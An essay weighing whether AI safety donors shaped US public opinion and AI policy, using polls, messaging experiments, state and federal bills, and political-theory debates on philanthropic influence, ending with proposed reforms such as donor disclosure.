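| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026, 1,397 adults) |
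| Quinnipiac: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026, 1,397 adults) |
| Navigator: wants more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |

Nearly all of the rise in concern that Pew measured came between December 2022 and August 2023. Concern then stayed within two points of 52% for three years, while Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Gallup's figure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, when the donors were giving more than ever. If the money was driving public opinion, it is strange that opinion moved so little as funding grew.

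### ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks before Pew's December 2022 survey began. Over the next eight months, tens of millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and read about students cheating with it and the jobs it might replace. Their experience is an obvious explanation for the 14-point jump in concern. Open Philanthropy had been paying for work on AI risk since before OpenAI existed, yet concern rose by only one point in the year before ChatGPT.

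In the same eight months, however, the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Donors funded both organisations, and both texts made news around the world. An open letter costs very little, so the donors could have had a large effect in 2023 without a large increase in spending. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the letters from that of the product, because the public encountered both at almost the same time.

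The letters probably owed much of their coverage to ChatGPT. Few newspapers would have put a warning about AI on the front page a year earlier. The extinction statement was also news because its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A donor can pay someone to collect signatures, but these men could easily get interviews without a donor's help. Dario Amodei's 2025 warning about jobs, which annoyed Sacks when Barack Obama shared it, is another example of a chief executive drawing attention to AI's risks.

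### The rise among young adults

The polls from 2025 and 2026 fit the critics' account better. Concern rose by 8 points in Gallup's survey and 11 in Quinnipiac's in the year after some AI safety groups began paying online video makers. Gallup found the largest increase among adults under 30, the group most likely to see a video on TikTok or YouTube. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% a year later. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew also found rising concern in this age group.

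The videos are still unlikely to be the main cause. Gallup's figure for young adults had already risen nine points between 2024 and 2025, when the programmes for creators had barely started. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose even faster the following year, from 62% to 75%. Many people under 30 are looking for their first job or have just found one, so they had reason to worry about jobs even if they never saw the videos.

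The cost also makes this explanation hard to believe. Roughly 50 million Americans are aged 18 to 29, so a rise of 11 points means about 5.5 million more people with a negative view. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $1.2 million a year on its accelerator, or about 22 cents per person persuaded if the accelerator had caused the whole rise. Other groups paid creators too, but even a budget ten times as large would come to only about $2 per person, and political campaigns usually pay far more than that to change someone's mind. A few videos might have done unusually well, which could explain a small part of the rise.

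The security incidents of summer 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation came too late to affect these figures, since Quinnipiac did its interviews in March and Gallup in May. The effect of those events on public concern is harder to measure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, but it gives no earlier result for comparison. Navigator did one survey before the summer and one after, and the six-point rise between them could have come from the incidents, Coxon's resignation, the election campaign or all three.

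### What people worry about

Concern about jobs appears in nearly every poll. In Pew Research Center's survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected this over the next ten years. In Quinnipiac University polling, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. A separate Gallup poll in May 2026 found that about seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities.

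The donors did not pay to spread most of these worries, and Weiss-Blatt left grants for work on jobs and privacy out of her total. Humans First did campaign on data centres, but local groups were fighting them before it arrived.

Quinnipiac's results do leave some room for persuasion. Although 70% of adults expected fewer jobs, only 30% of workers were even somewhat concerned about losing their own job to AI. Most people who expect job losses must therefore be relying on something other than their own workplace, such as the news, their friends or the predictions of technology executives. Donors could in principle have supplied some of those predictions, but the best-known ones came from people like Amodei, who sell the technology.

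The public also shares the donors' main worry, at least when pollsters mention it. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, about as many as wanted the government to protect workers. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, according to Roser.

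People who have never thought about extinction can still say they are "somewhat concerned" when a telephone interviewer raises it. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group with close ties to effective altruism, avoided this problem by asking British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without suggesting any. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. The two surveys were conducted two years apart in different countries, so some of the difference between their results may reflect a real difference in opinion. Even so, after a decade of grants, British adults named AI about as often as natural disasters, which 10% mentioned.

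### Which messages move people

Experiments can show cause more directly than polls because researchers randomly assign the messages people see. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. According to a Neuroscience News summary, the catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but they worried much more about immediate harms.

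The donors' message can influence people who see it. This supports the critics, but an effect measured just after someone reads a headline may not last. The same experiments are evidence against the other group of critics, who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because readers of the catastrophic headlines worried about immediate harms as much as before. Legislators might still be easier to distract than the public, since a committee has time for only a few bills.

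Getting people to do anything about extinction is much harder. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a preregistered experiment with 3,467 British adults. The lab had them read about one of several harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's Manifund proposal for funding this kind of research, describes the intended outcomes, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

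The lab turned the results into a score for each harm. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. The scale appears to be relative, with the most effective message set at 100. If zero means no effect, reading about extinction moved people about a seventh as much as reading about environmental damage. The scores don't appear to be percentages of people who took action.

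The issues that frighten people may not be the ones they act on. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* mentions the same lab's finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, and The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* describes it similarly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reached much the same conclusion about action in a test with 1,063 people, where messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst.

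Both sets of researchers want to help campaigners win stronger rules, so their work needs the same scrutiny as other work from that side. But they had no obvious reason to find that the movement's best-known message was its weakest. In a proposal seeking $52,750 to study how to start a mass movement, the lab complained of a "mobilization gap" and said there were no mass demonstrations about AI. This suggests that donors had not already bought such a movement.

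PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of the most advanced AI, organised a protest in London in early 2026 with a newer group called Pull the Plug. By Transformer's estimate, about 300 people were there at its peak, which made it the largest AI protest Britain had seen. Many talked about data centres, water, or companies copying artists' work. Some feared extinction, but there were too few of them to make up a crowd that size.

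These studies will also make the donors' influence harder to detect. If AI safety groups follow the advice in 2027 and spend most of their publicity budget on children and jobs, either the donors' message or ordinary experience could explain a rise in concern about those issues. Pollsters could no longer tell which was responsible by asking people what they worry about.

Messages that favor AI can also change opinion. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of 2,142 Americans about ways AI could help the environment, which lowered their support for regulation. AI companies have advertised their products' benefits for years, with much more money than the safety groups have. The public has been exposed to both kinds of persuasion and is still concerned.

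### Countries with little AI safety money

Nobody seems to publish a breakdown of AI safety grants by country, but most of the best-known groups are in the United States and Britain. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil society's response to AI as small and concentrated in the richer countries of the Global North. If the money caused the concern, we would expect people in the United States and Britain to worry more than people elsewhere.

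*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports responses to Pew's question in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. The table shows the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI, and the share who had heard or read a lot about it.

| Country | More concerned than excited | Had heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 47% |
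| Italy | 50% | 45% |
| Brazil | 48% | 22% |
| Greece | 47% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 41% |
| Germany | 29% | 51% |
| South Korea | 16% | 21% |

Among the countries Pew Research Center surveyed, concern about AI was highest in the United States, as the critics would expect, but it was equally high in Italy. Britain has ControlAI, a large research community and years of grants, yet its people were less worried than Brazilians. Brazil is especially hard for the theory to explain, because the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was less than half that in the United States, yet concern was almost as high. Pew also found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited by it. A successful campaign of fear should have produced the opposite pattern, though people who already like technology probably also read more about it.

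This comparison has weaknesses. American films, videos and news reach Italy and Brazil, so the donors have some influence there too. Pew interviewed people by telephone in some places, face to face in others and mostly online in the United States, and people may admit to different feelings in each setting. South Korea's 16% suggests that national attitudes to technology matter a great deal, which also weakens Sacks's comparison between America and China. Still, Sacks's argument implies that people should be more concerned in countries where the donors spent more, and that is mostly not the case.

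### What happened to the bills

Donors could have changed policy by persuading officials, even if they had little effect on the public. California's SB 1047 is the closest to a direct test, because groups the donors funded sponsored it. They got it through both houses of the legislature despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author.

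The sponsors seem to have had real but limited influence. SB 1047 might not have existed without them, and SB 53 probably would not have existed without SB 1047. But the governor, whom the industry had also lobbied, vetoed SB 1047, the stronger bill, and SB 53 passed after its author had dropped much of what the companies disliked.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws was a much bigger victory for regulation, but the donors' part in it is harder to find. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, a Semafor column, Weigel (2025) quoted Senator Chris Murphy explaining that people want AI but "want to be protected from abuse". The politicians in his account talked about lost jobs, electricity prices, states' rights and chatbots giving children fatal advice. None of those he quoted mentioned extinction. AI safety groups had also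 lobbied against the ban, but as one part of a much broader coalition.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the federal government's turn towards testing in 2026 to one Anthropic model, Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that officials considered it a threat to national security. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 120 companies use Mythos instead of about 50. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but by May 2026 the administration was discussing a formal review of new models before release.

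Platformer's founder, Casey Newton, has conflicts of interest. His fiancé works at Anthropic, as he disclosed in the column, and Tarbell later paid for his podcast with Kevin Roose. But Newton relied partly on New York Times reporting about the review, and the administration's actions support his explanation, since the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

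The policy that followed was weaker than the compulsory approval Humans First had asked for in its letter. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Trump's order of 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before releasing it. Companies could decline, and officials had no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). That spring the administration was also pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their states' AI bills.

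The donors did contribute indirectly to the concern, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in the company whose model alarmed the White House. But investing in that company is very different from what Sacks meant by propaganda.

### Ideas kept ready for a crisis

A critic can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that the donors may have decided how governments responded to the alarm, even if they did not cause it. An official who is suddenly worried about AI needs a proposal and someone who understands it, usually within weeks. The donors had spent ten years funding such proposals and people who understood them. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s. Specialists work on a proposal for years while nobody in power is interested, then offer it when an event makes politicians look for a solution.

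On this view, the event and the money were both necessary for a policy, so it makes no sense to ask which one caused it. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 50% chance of leading to a testing rule if experts have a plan ready, and a 30% chance if they don't. Donors who pay for the plan don't cause the incidents, but 20 of every 50 resulting rules, or 40%, would not exist without them. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the polls can't be used to estimate them, since the effect would be the same if the public had never heard of the donors.

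Several facts support the reply. The office that tests models for Trump dates from Biden's presidency, so the staff and methods existed before Mythos did. RAND, which counted Open Philanthropy among its funders, wrote drafts for Biden's order. That order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, the number that the California and New York bills later used. Specialists chose that number, and it was never a demand of public protests. The critics' case would be considerably stronger if someone showed that a funded group had proposed it first.

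In Congress, Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the Hugging Face incident became public. His staff is unlikely to have written the whole bill in that time, so somebody had probably been working on it already. That could have been a funded adviser or a member of Lieu's own staff, since he is one of the few members of Congress with a degree in computer science.

Other evidence suggests that governments needed the donors less than this. The June order was mainly about models that can break into computer systems, and American intelligence agencies have employed experts on that subject for decades. Officials could also copy Britain's testing system, according to the Times report that Platformer quoted. But Britain's example doesn't clearly show that governments can make policy without the donors, because its testing institute hired from the same small field. Its chief scientist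 was Geoffrey Irving, who now runs Resolution with Coefficient's money.

Specialists can also write proposals after the event. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen Trump's order, and its page is dated October, four months after he signed the order. Having a plan ready was not enough to get SB 1047 enacted, since the bill reached Newsom's desk before any event had alarmed him enough to sign it.

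The best test would be to compare the administration's testing rules with what funded groups had proposed before Mythos. Whole passages that matched would clearly show that the donors' preparation mattered, while rules that resembled the intelligence agencies' existing procedures would suggest that it didn't. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison, because the administration finished its framework in August but had not published the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

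The AI industry keeps policy ideas ready too. Less than five months after the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, Weigel reported that the proposal was back.

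## When is philanthropic influence on policy objectionable?

Political theorists have argued for years about whether it is wrong for unelected donors to influence policy, usually with schools and the Gates Foundation in mind. Most of their arguments also apply to the donors who may have shaped how governments responded to AI.

### Power without voters or customers

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known case against large donors in *Just Giving* (2018). He argues from the idea that power over public matters should be accountable. A company that sells bad products loses customers, and a politician who passes bad laws can lose an election, but a foundation that makes bad grants has no customers or voters to lose. Its influence depends on the size of its endowment and can outlast its founder, and taxpayers cover part of the cost. Reich concludes that foundations are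 an oddity in a democracy and need special justification.

The economist Christopher Coyne objected that setting up a foundation is a form of consumption, like buying a fancy car. Reich replied, in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, that if so, Coyne should want donors to pay sales tax and lose their tax incentives. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar given, a $100 million gift costs the donor $65 million and the Treasury $35 million, but only the donor chooses how the money is spent. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Whither Big Philanthropy* points out that American tax law also benefits wealthy donors far more than ordinary ones.

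The tax argument does not fit the AI dispute well. Donors can deduct gifts to a research charity but not to a super PAC or a 501(c)(4). If the subsidy were the main problem, Coefficient's $10 million for a mathematician's institute would be worse than the $15 million that Public First spent on Alex Bores. Few critics think so, which suggests they object more to donors' power than to the tax break.

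Reich has links to people on one side of this dispute. Until 2019 he sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, and he advised the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that some decisions belong to citizens as equals. A donor who gains control over one of these decisions takes it away from everyone else, even if the donor means well and the results are good. This argument doesn't depend on the subsidy. In Wisehart's interview with her, *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she gave the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered to help states apply for federal education money if their plans matched its priorities. Rich people used their money to get the policy they preferred, without bribing any official.

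She also thinks donors can be paternalistic, treating the people they help as poor judges of their own good. This objection applies less well to AI safety, since donors who fear extinction are trying to protect themselves along with everyone else.

Theodore Lechterman complained that Saunders-Hastings gives no rule for telling public matters from private ones. In *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, she answered that nobody can settle which matters are public before the people affected have argued about it. The dispute matters little here, because rules for a technology that could affect everyone are a public matter on any plausible view.

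A more serious problem for her argument is that paying someone to argue for a policy doesn't decide it. Congress can ignore a think tank, and Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that donor-funded groups had sponsored. In the Boston Review debate, Scott Nielsen defended foundations by saying they champion ideas and don't directly make policy. Reich replied that a foundation's ability to champion ideas depends on how much money it has, so citizens still don't have an equal voice.

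I think both views are partly right, and that whether the influence is objectionable depends on how close the funded person is to the decision. A sponsored video leaves the decision with viewers and the people they elect. RAND was much closer to the decision when it wrote drafts for Biden's executive order.

### Crowding out and the narrow circle

Other critics are concerned less with who has power than with how the donors used it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton study how people come to share the ideas behind AI safety. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and methods of producing knowledge, and examine web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a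 job building language models and only later realises how much the same community is influencing companies and governments.

Money helps this community grow without anyone giving orders. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some professors used grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of teaching for a semester and did not think further about the source of the money. She had also seen forum users advise one another to play down links to effective altruism. She said that with more disclosure, "you'd start to see how some of these voices are crowding out ...".

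In the same conversation, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said that effective altruist nonprofits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. That figure is probably too high, because it is about equal to Horizon's average yearly income from 2022 to 2024, and Horizon also places people in agencies and think tanks.

In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that the donors' concerns would crowd out others. They say longtermists count the harm to every future generation, so even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any injury to people alive now. They add that because people who reason this way also control a lot of money, present harms lose out whenever addressing them competes with preventing extinction. They accept that work on near and distant risks could be complementary, but say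 one framework "is designed to override the other".

The donors' priorities don't depend on longtermism, however. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today comes to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. AlgorithmWatch's better objection is to the 1% itself. Nobody has ever built superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk, and such figures come from asking experts for their estimates.

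The position paper's evidence of influence is weaker than its theory. It notes that Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is a much more likely reason for his selection.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the crowding-out argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk, who co-wrote this reply to the argument, works for the Future of Life Institute, one of the accused groups. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. According to the argument, these effects distract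 people from present harms.

They found little support for most of this. ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than warnings of extinction do. Executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually by downplaying risks. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same season he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, and Biden's order covered bias and fraud as well as dangerous models.

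These examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done without the donors. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cannot show this either, because they tested individual readers. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts their result but says it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

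Groups working on present harms probably did not lose much money to AI safety. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had not taken an interest in superintelligence, they would more likely have spent the money on malaria or farm animals than on audits of hiring software. Legislators' time and researchers' careers are harder to replace than money. Counting congressional hearings on bias, surveillance and catastrophic risk before and after 2022 would be a better test of whether AI safety drew attention away from present harms than any survey of readers.

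More evidence supports the charge that a narrow circle sets the agenda, and some of it comes from Transformer, a publication that circle funds. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder later led safety at the federal government's AI testing centre and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Many researchers in the field publish on forums and preprint sites, where most people who respond already know them.

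Such a circle can influence science as well as policy. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a neural network do) "misguided", and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Open Philanthropy had funded his group, so his complaint is also evidence that grantees can criticize research that funders favor.

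### What donors can do that voters and markets don't

Reich then defends foundations because they are good at what he calls discovery. Companies seldom pay for work that has no customers, and politicians seldom plan far beyond the next election. A foundation can support an unpopular idea for twenty years, and governments can then adopt it if it works. In the Boston Review debate, he said that policy ideas from foundations are acceptable if they "come to win the approval of citizens and public officials". He added that public research money is exposed to politics, citing a Senate vote to cut nearly all federal science grants for political science.

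Early funding for AI safety fits this defence well. Academics considered the field "very fringe" until recently, the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. US administrations of both parties have since tested advanced models for some of the dangers the field studied.

The defence is weaker for what the donors do now. AI safety is no longer a neglected subject, and a funder that has already decided which law it wants and pays people to get it passed discovers little. Reich's argument covers experiments that might fail, so it would justify a grant for an unproven way of controlling AI more easily than another round of advertisements.

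Donors also say they counterbalance companies with far more money. Reich made a similar point about schools, where the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year in grants was "puny" compared with more than $600 billion of public spending. In AI, Meta alone put $110 million into super PACs. Without philanthropists, legislators might get technical advice mainly from the firms they are trying to regulate.

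But balancing one wealthy group against another doesn't give ordinary citizens any more say. Boston Review's *Co-opting Nonprofits* observes that the people who create foundations are often campaign donors themselves or close to them, which makes foundations a weak source of pluralism. A counterweight that owns shares in one of the companies can also be accused of regulatory capture. And the counterweight argument only justifies spending enough to match the other side, so it can't justify the safety side's spending in the Bores race, which was more than twice that of its opponents.

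### When the source of money is evidence

Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who funded it, so anyone who can check an argument directly should do that and ignore who paid for it. But most officials can't check every argument and have to decide whom to trust. Who paid can then be useful evidence, even when everyone is honest.

Suppose 100 researchers study whether AI could escape human control, and 20 of them are very worried by the end. A funder supports 16 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. All of its grantees say what they believe. An official who meets only the grantees will find that 80% are very worried, compared with 20% of all the researchers. The official would learn more by reading the best paper on each side than by counting experts.

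Selection matters most for forecasts and judgements, because outsiders can't easily test them. It matters much less for events like the Hugging Face incident, which the companies involved disclosed themselves.

Money can also affect which criticisms people publish. Members of the effective altruism movement wrote *It’s been a rough few months, hasn’t it?*, a critique of the movement that is more than 20,000 words long. Most of them held insecure jobs that depended on grants, or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They criticised the movement anyway, but others in their position may have decided not to, and there is no way to know how many.

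### Conservative lawyers and climate opponents

The donors' closest predecessors may be the funders of the American conservative legal movement, whose history Steven Teles tells in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). Liberal lawyers had built a strong network by the 1970s, with help from the Ford Foundation. The first conservative law firms set up to oppose them did poorly, partly because they were too close to the businesses that funded them. Later donors, especially the Olin Foundation, paid for the study of law and economics at elite universities and for the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that holds debates and takes no official positions on policy.

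Teles argues that the donors tried many things, dropped some that failed, and gave people they trusted years to produce results, rather than following a master plan. Open Philanthropy funded Horizon and RAND in much the same way. Donors can also achieve a lot without giving instructions. Lawyers from the Federalist Society, for example, later became judges throughout the federal courts.

Liberals who object to Olin's grants have to explain why Ford's were acceptable. Similarly, after the education historian Diane Ravitch criticised three foundations for jointly promoting school reform, Reich asked her whether she would have celebrated if they had promoted the reforms she preferred.

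Robert Brulle's *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014) describes a case that more people find objectionable. Brulle studied 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change between 2003 and 2010. Their combined income was just over $900 million a year, but he could trace an average of only $64 million of it, about 7%, to foundations. He also found signs that donors were increasingly hiding their gifts by sending them through other charities.

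Some news reports treated the $900 million as money spent fighting climate policy, although many of the organisations also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects. The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion figure for AI "doomers" similarly includes money for work on other subjects.

AI safety funding is more concentrated than the money Brulle studied, but it is much less hidden because its largest donor publishes most of its grants. In the climate debate, anyone could check the claims of the scientists' opponents against temperature records. There is no such record for human extinction, so outsiders can't tell from results whether a funder is stubborn or correct and have to look at how it treats people who disagree.

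### Four tests for any side

These arguments suggest four tests that don't depend on whether one likes the donor's cause.

| Test | What a funder needs to do | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Let people learn who paid while the information still matters | Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors |
| Independence | Let grantees disagree in public without losing money | The early conservative law firms, which were too close to their business backers |
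| Diversity | Avoid being the only thing keeping a group alive | The Tarbell Center, which got 89% of its recorded gifts from Coefficient |
| Openness | Pay for work that could prove the funder wrong | Any funder that supports only people who already agree with it |

Coefficient is more open to opposing views than its critics suggest. In 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and some prizes went to people who thought AI was less dangerous than the organization did. However, prizes are a small part of its spending, and its own staff and judges framed the questions.

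The same tests apply to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it announced that it would spend $500 million over five years to shift influence over AI from a few companies to the public. It would spend about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI in 2026. Its subjects include jobs, education and democracy, so its priorities are much closer to AlgorithmWatch's than to Coefficient's.

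Humanity AI named its members when it launched, which is good disclosure. But some of the money goes into a shared fund, which makes it harder to tell which foundation paid for a particular report. Having ten funders is also better than having one, because if they contributed equally, losing one would reduce the coalition's budget by only 10%. But they have chosen to act together, so a group that offends one member may worry about losing the support of the other nine.

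Openness to disagreement would be the hardest test for the Humanity AI coalition. It would pass if it funded good economists who expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys, or researchers who thought the risk of extinction deserved more attention than bias. People who want Coefficient to fund its sceptics should also want Humanity AI to fund its own.

MacArthur and Ford, two of Humanity AI's members, also support Press Forward, a separate $500 million effort to rescue local news, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Not So Fast*. A newspaper that takes Press Forward money and then reports on a group funded by Humanity AI has much the same conflict as NBC had when its Tarbell fellow wrote about the Future of Life Institute. Its readers should get the same kind of disclosure note.

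### Reforms and what they would cost

Lechterman proposes the most radical change, in his book and in his exchange with Saunders-Hastings. Every citizen would get equal vouchers to give to nonprofits, and nonprofits could use only vouchers to pay for spreading ideas. Rich people could buy more vouchers, but the price would rise with the amount they bought. If the first million dollars of vouchers cost $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on, a donor would pay $55 million to give $10 million in vouchers.

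This would greatly reduce the influence of any one donor. But officials would have to decide which activities count as spreading ideas, and American courts would probably reject such a limit on political speech. It would also leave neglected causes with little funding, since few voters would have given vouchers to AI safety in 2015. Companies could still lobby with their own money, so the donors' opponents might gain the most.

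Saunders-Hastings would allow tax deductions only for gifts with no conditions on their use. Donors could then no longer use a tax-deductible gift to dictate a project, but their choice of recipient would matter more. Her rule would not have affected Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, because RAND's chief executive could already spend them as he chose.

She has also suggested public grants that any citizen could apply for, with a jury or a lottery choosing the winners. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* argues for spreading these functions more widely. Reich thinks such grants would differ little from existing government research programmes, which politicians can cut when they dislike the results. Taxpayers would also cover the whole cost instead of part of it.

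Two other participants in the Boston Review debate, Pablo Eisenberg and Stanley Katz, proposed capping a foundation's assets, at $5 billion or $15 billion. A family could avoid the cap by setting up several foundations or giving through a company. Reich preferred to make foundations spend all their money by a fixed date. That would eventually end their power, but it would also limit their ability to plan for the long term, which is what justifies them, and give them more money to spend on influence in the meantime.

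The philosopher Seana Shiffrin worried about donors who take part in running the groups they fund, sometimes from a seat on the board. Reich agreed that modest changes in governance could help. A ban on such seats would have stopped Open Philanthropy from joining OpenAI's board in 2017. It would also have taken away the funder's best way to see how OpenAI was using the $30 million.

More disclosure would have fewer drawbacks than any of these. Groups that lobby or place staff in government could name everyone who gives more than, say, $50,000 a year. Some donors would stop giving and a few might face harassment, which is why courts protect donor lists, but most supporters give less than that and would not be named. Congress could also put the Senate's reports on fellows' pay online and require the same reports in the House, at almost no cost.

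*Co-opting Nonprofits* warns against expecting Congress or state legislatures to lead reform, but funders don't have to wait for them. Coefficient could set aside 5% of its $1 billion for critics of its views on AI and let an outside panel choose the recipients. It would have to expect much of this $50 million to go to work it thought mistaken, and some recipients to campaign against its other grantees.
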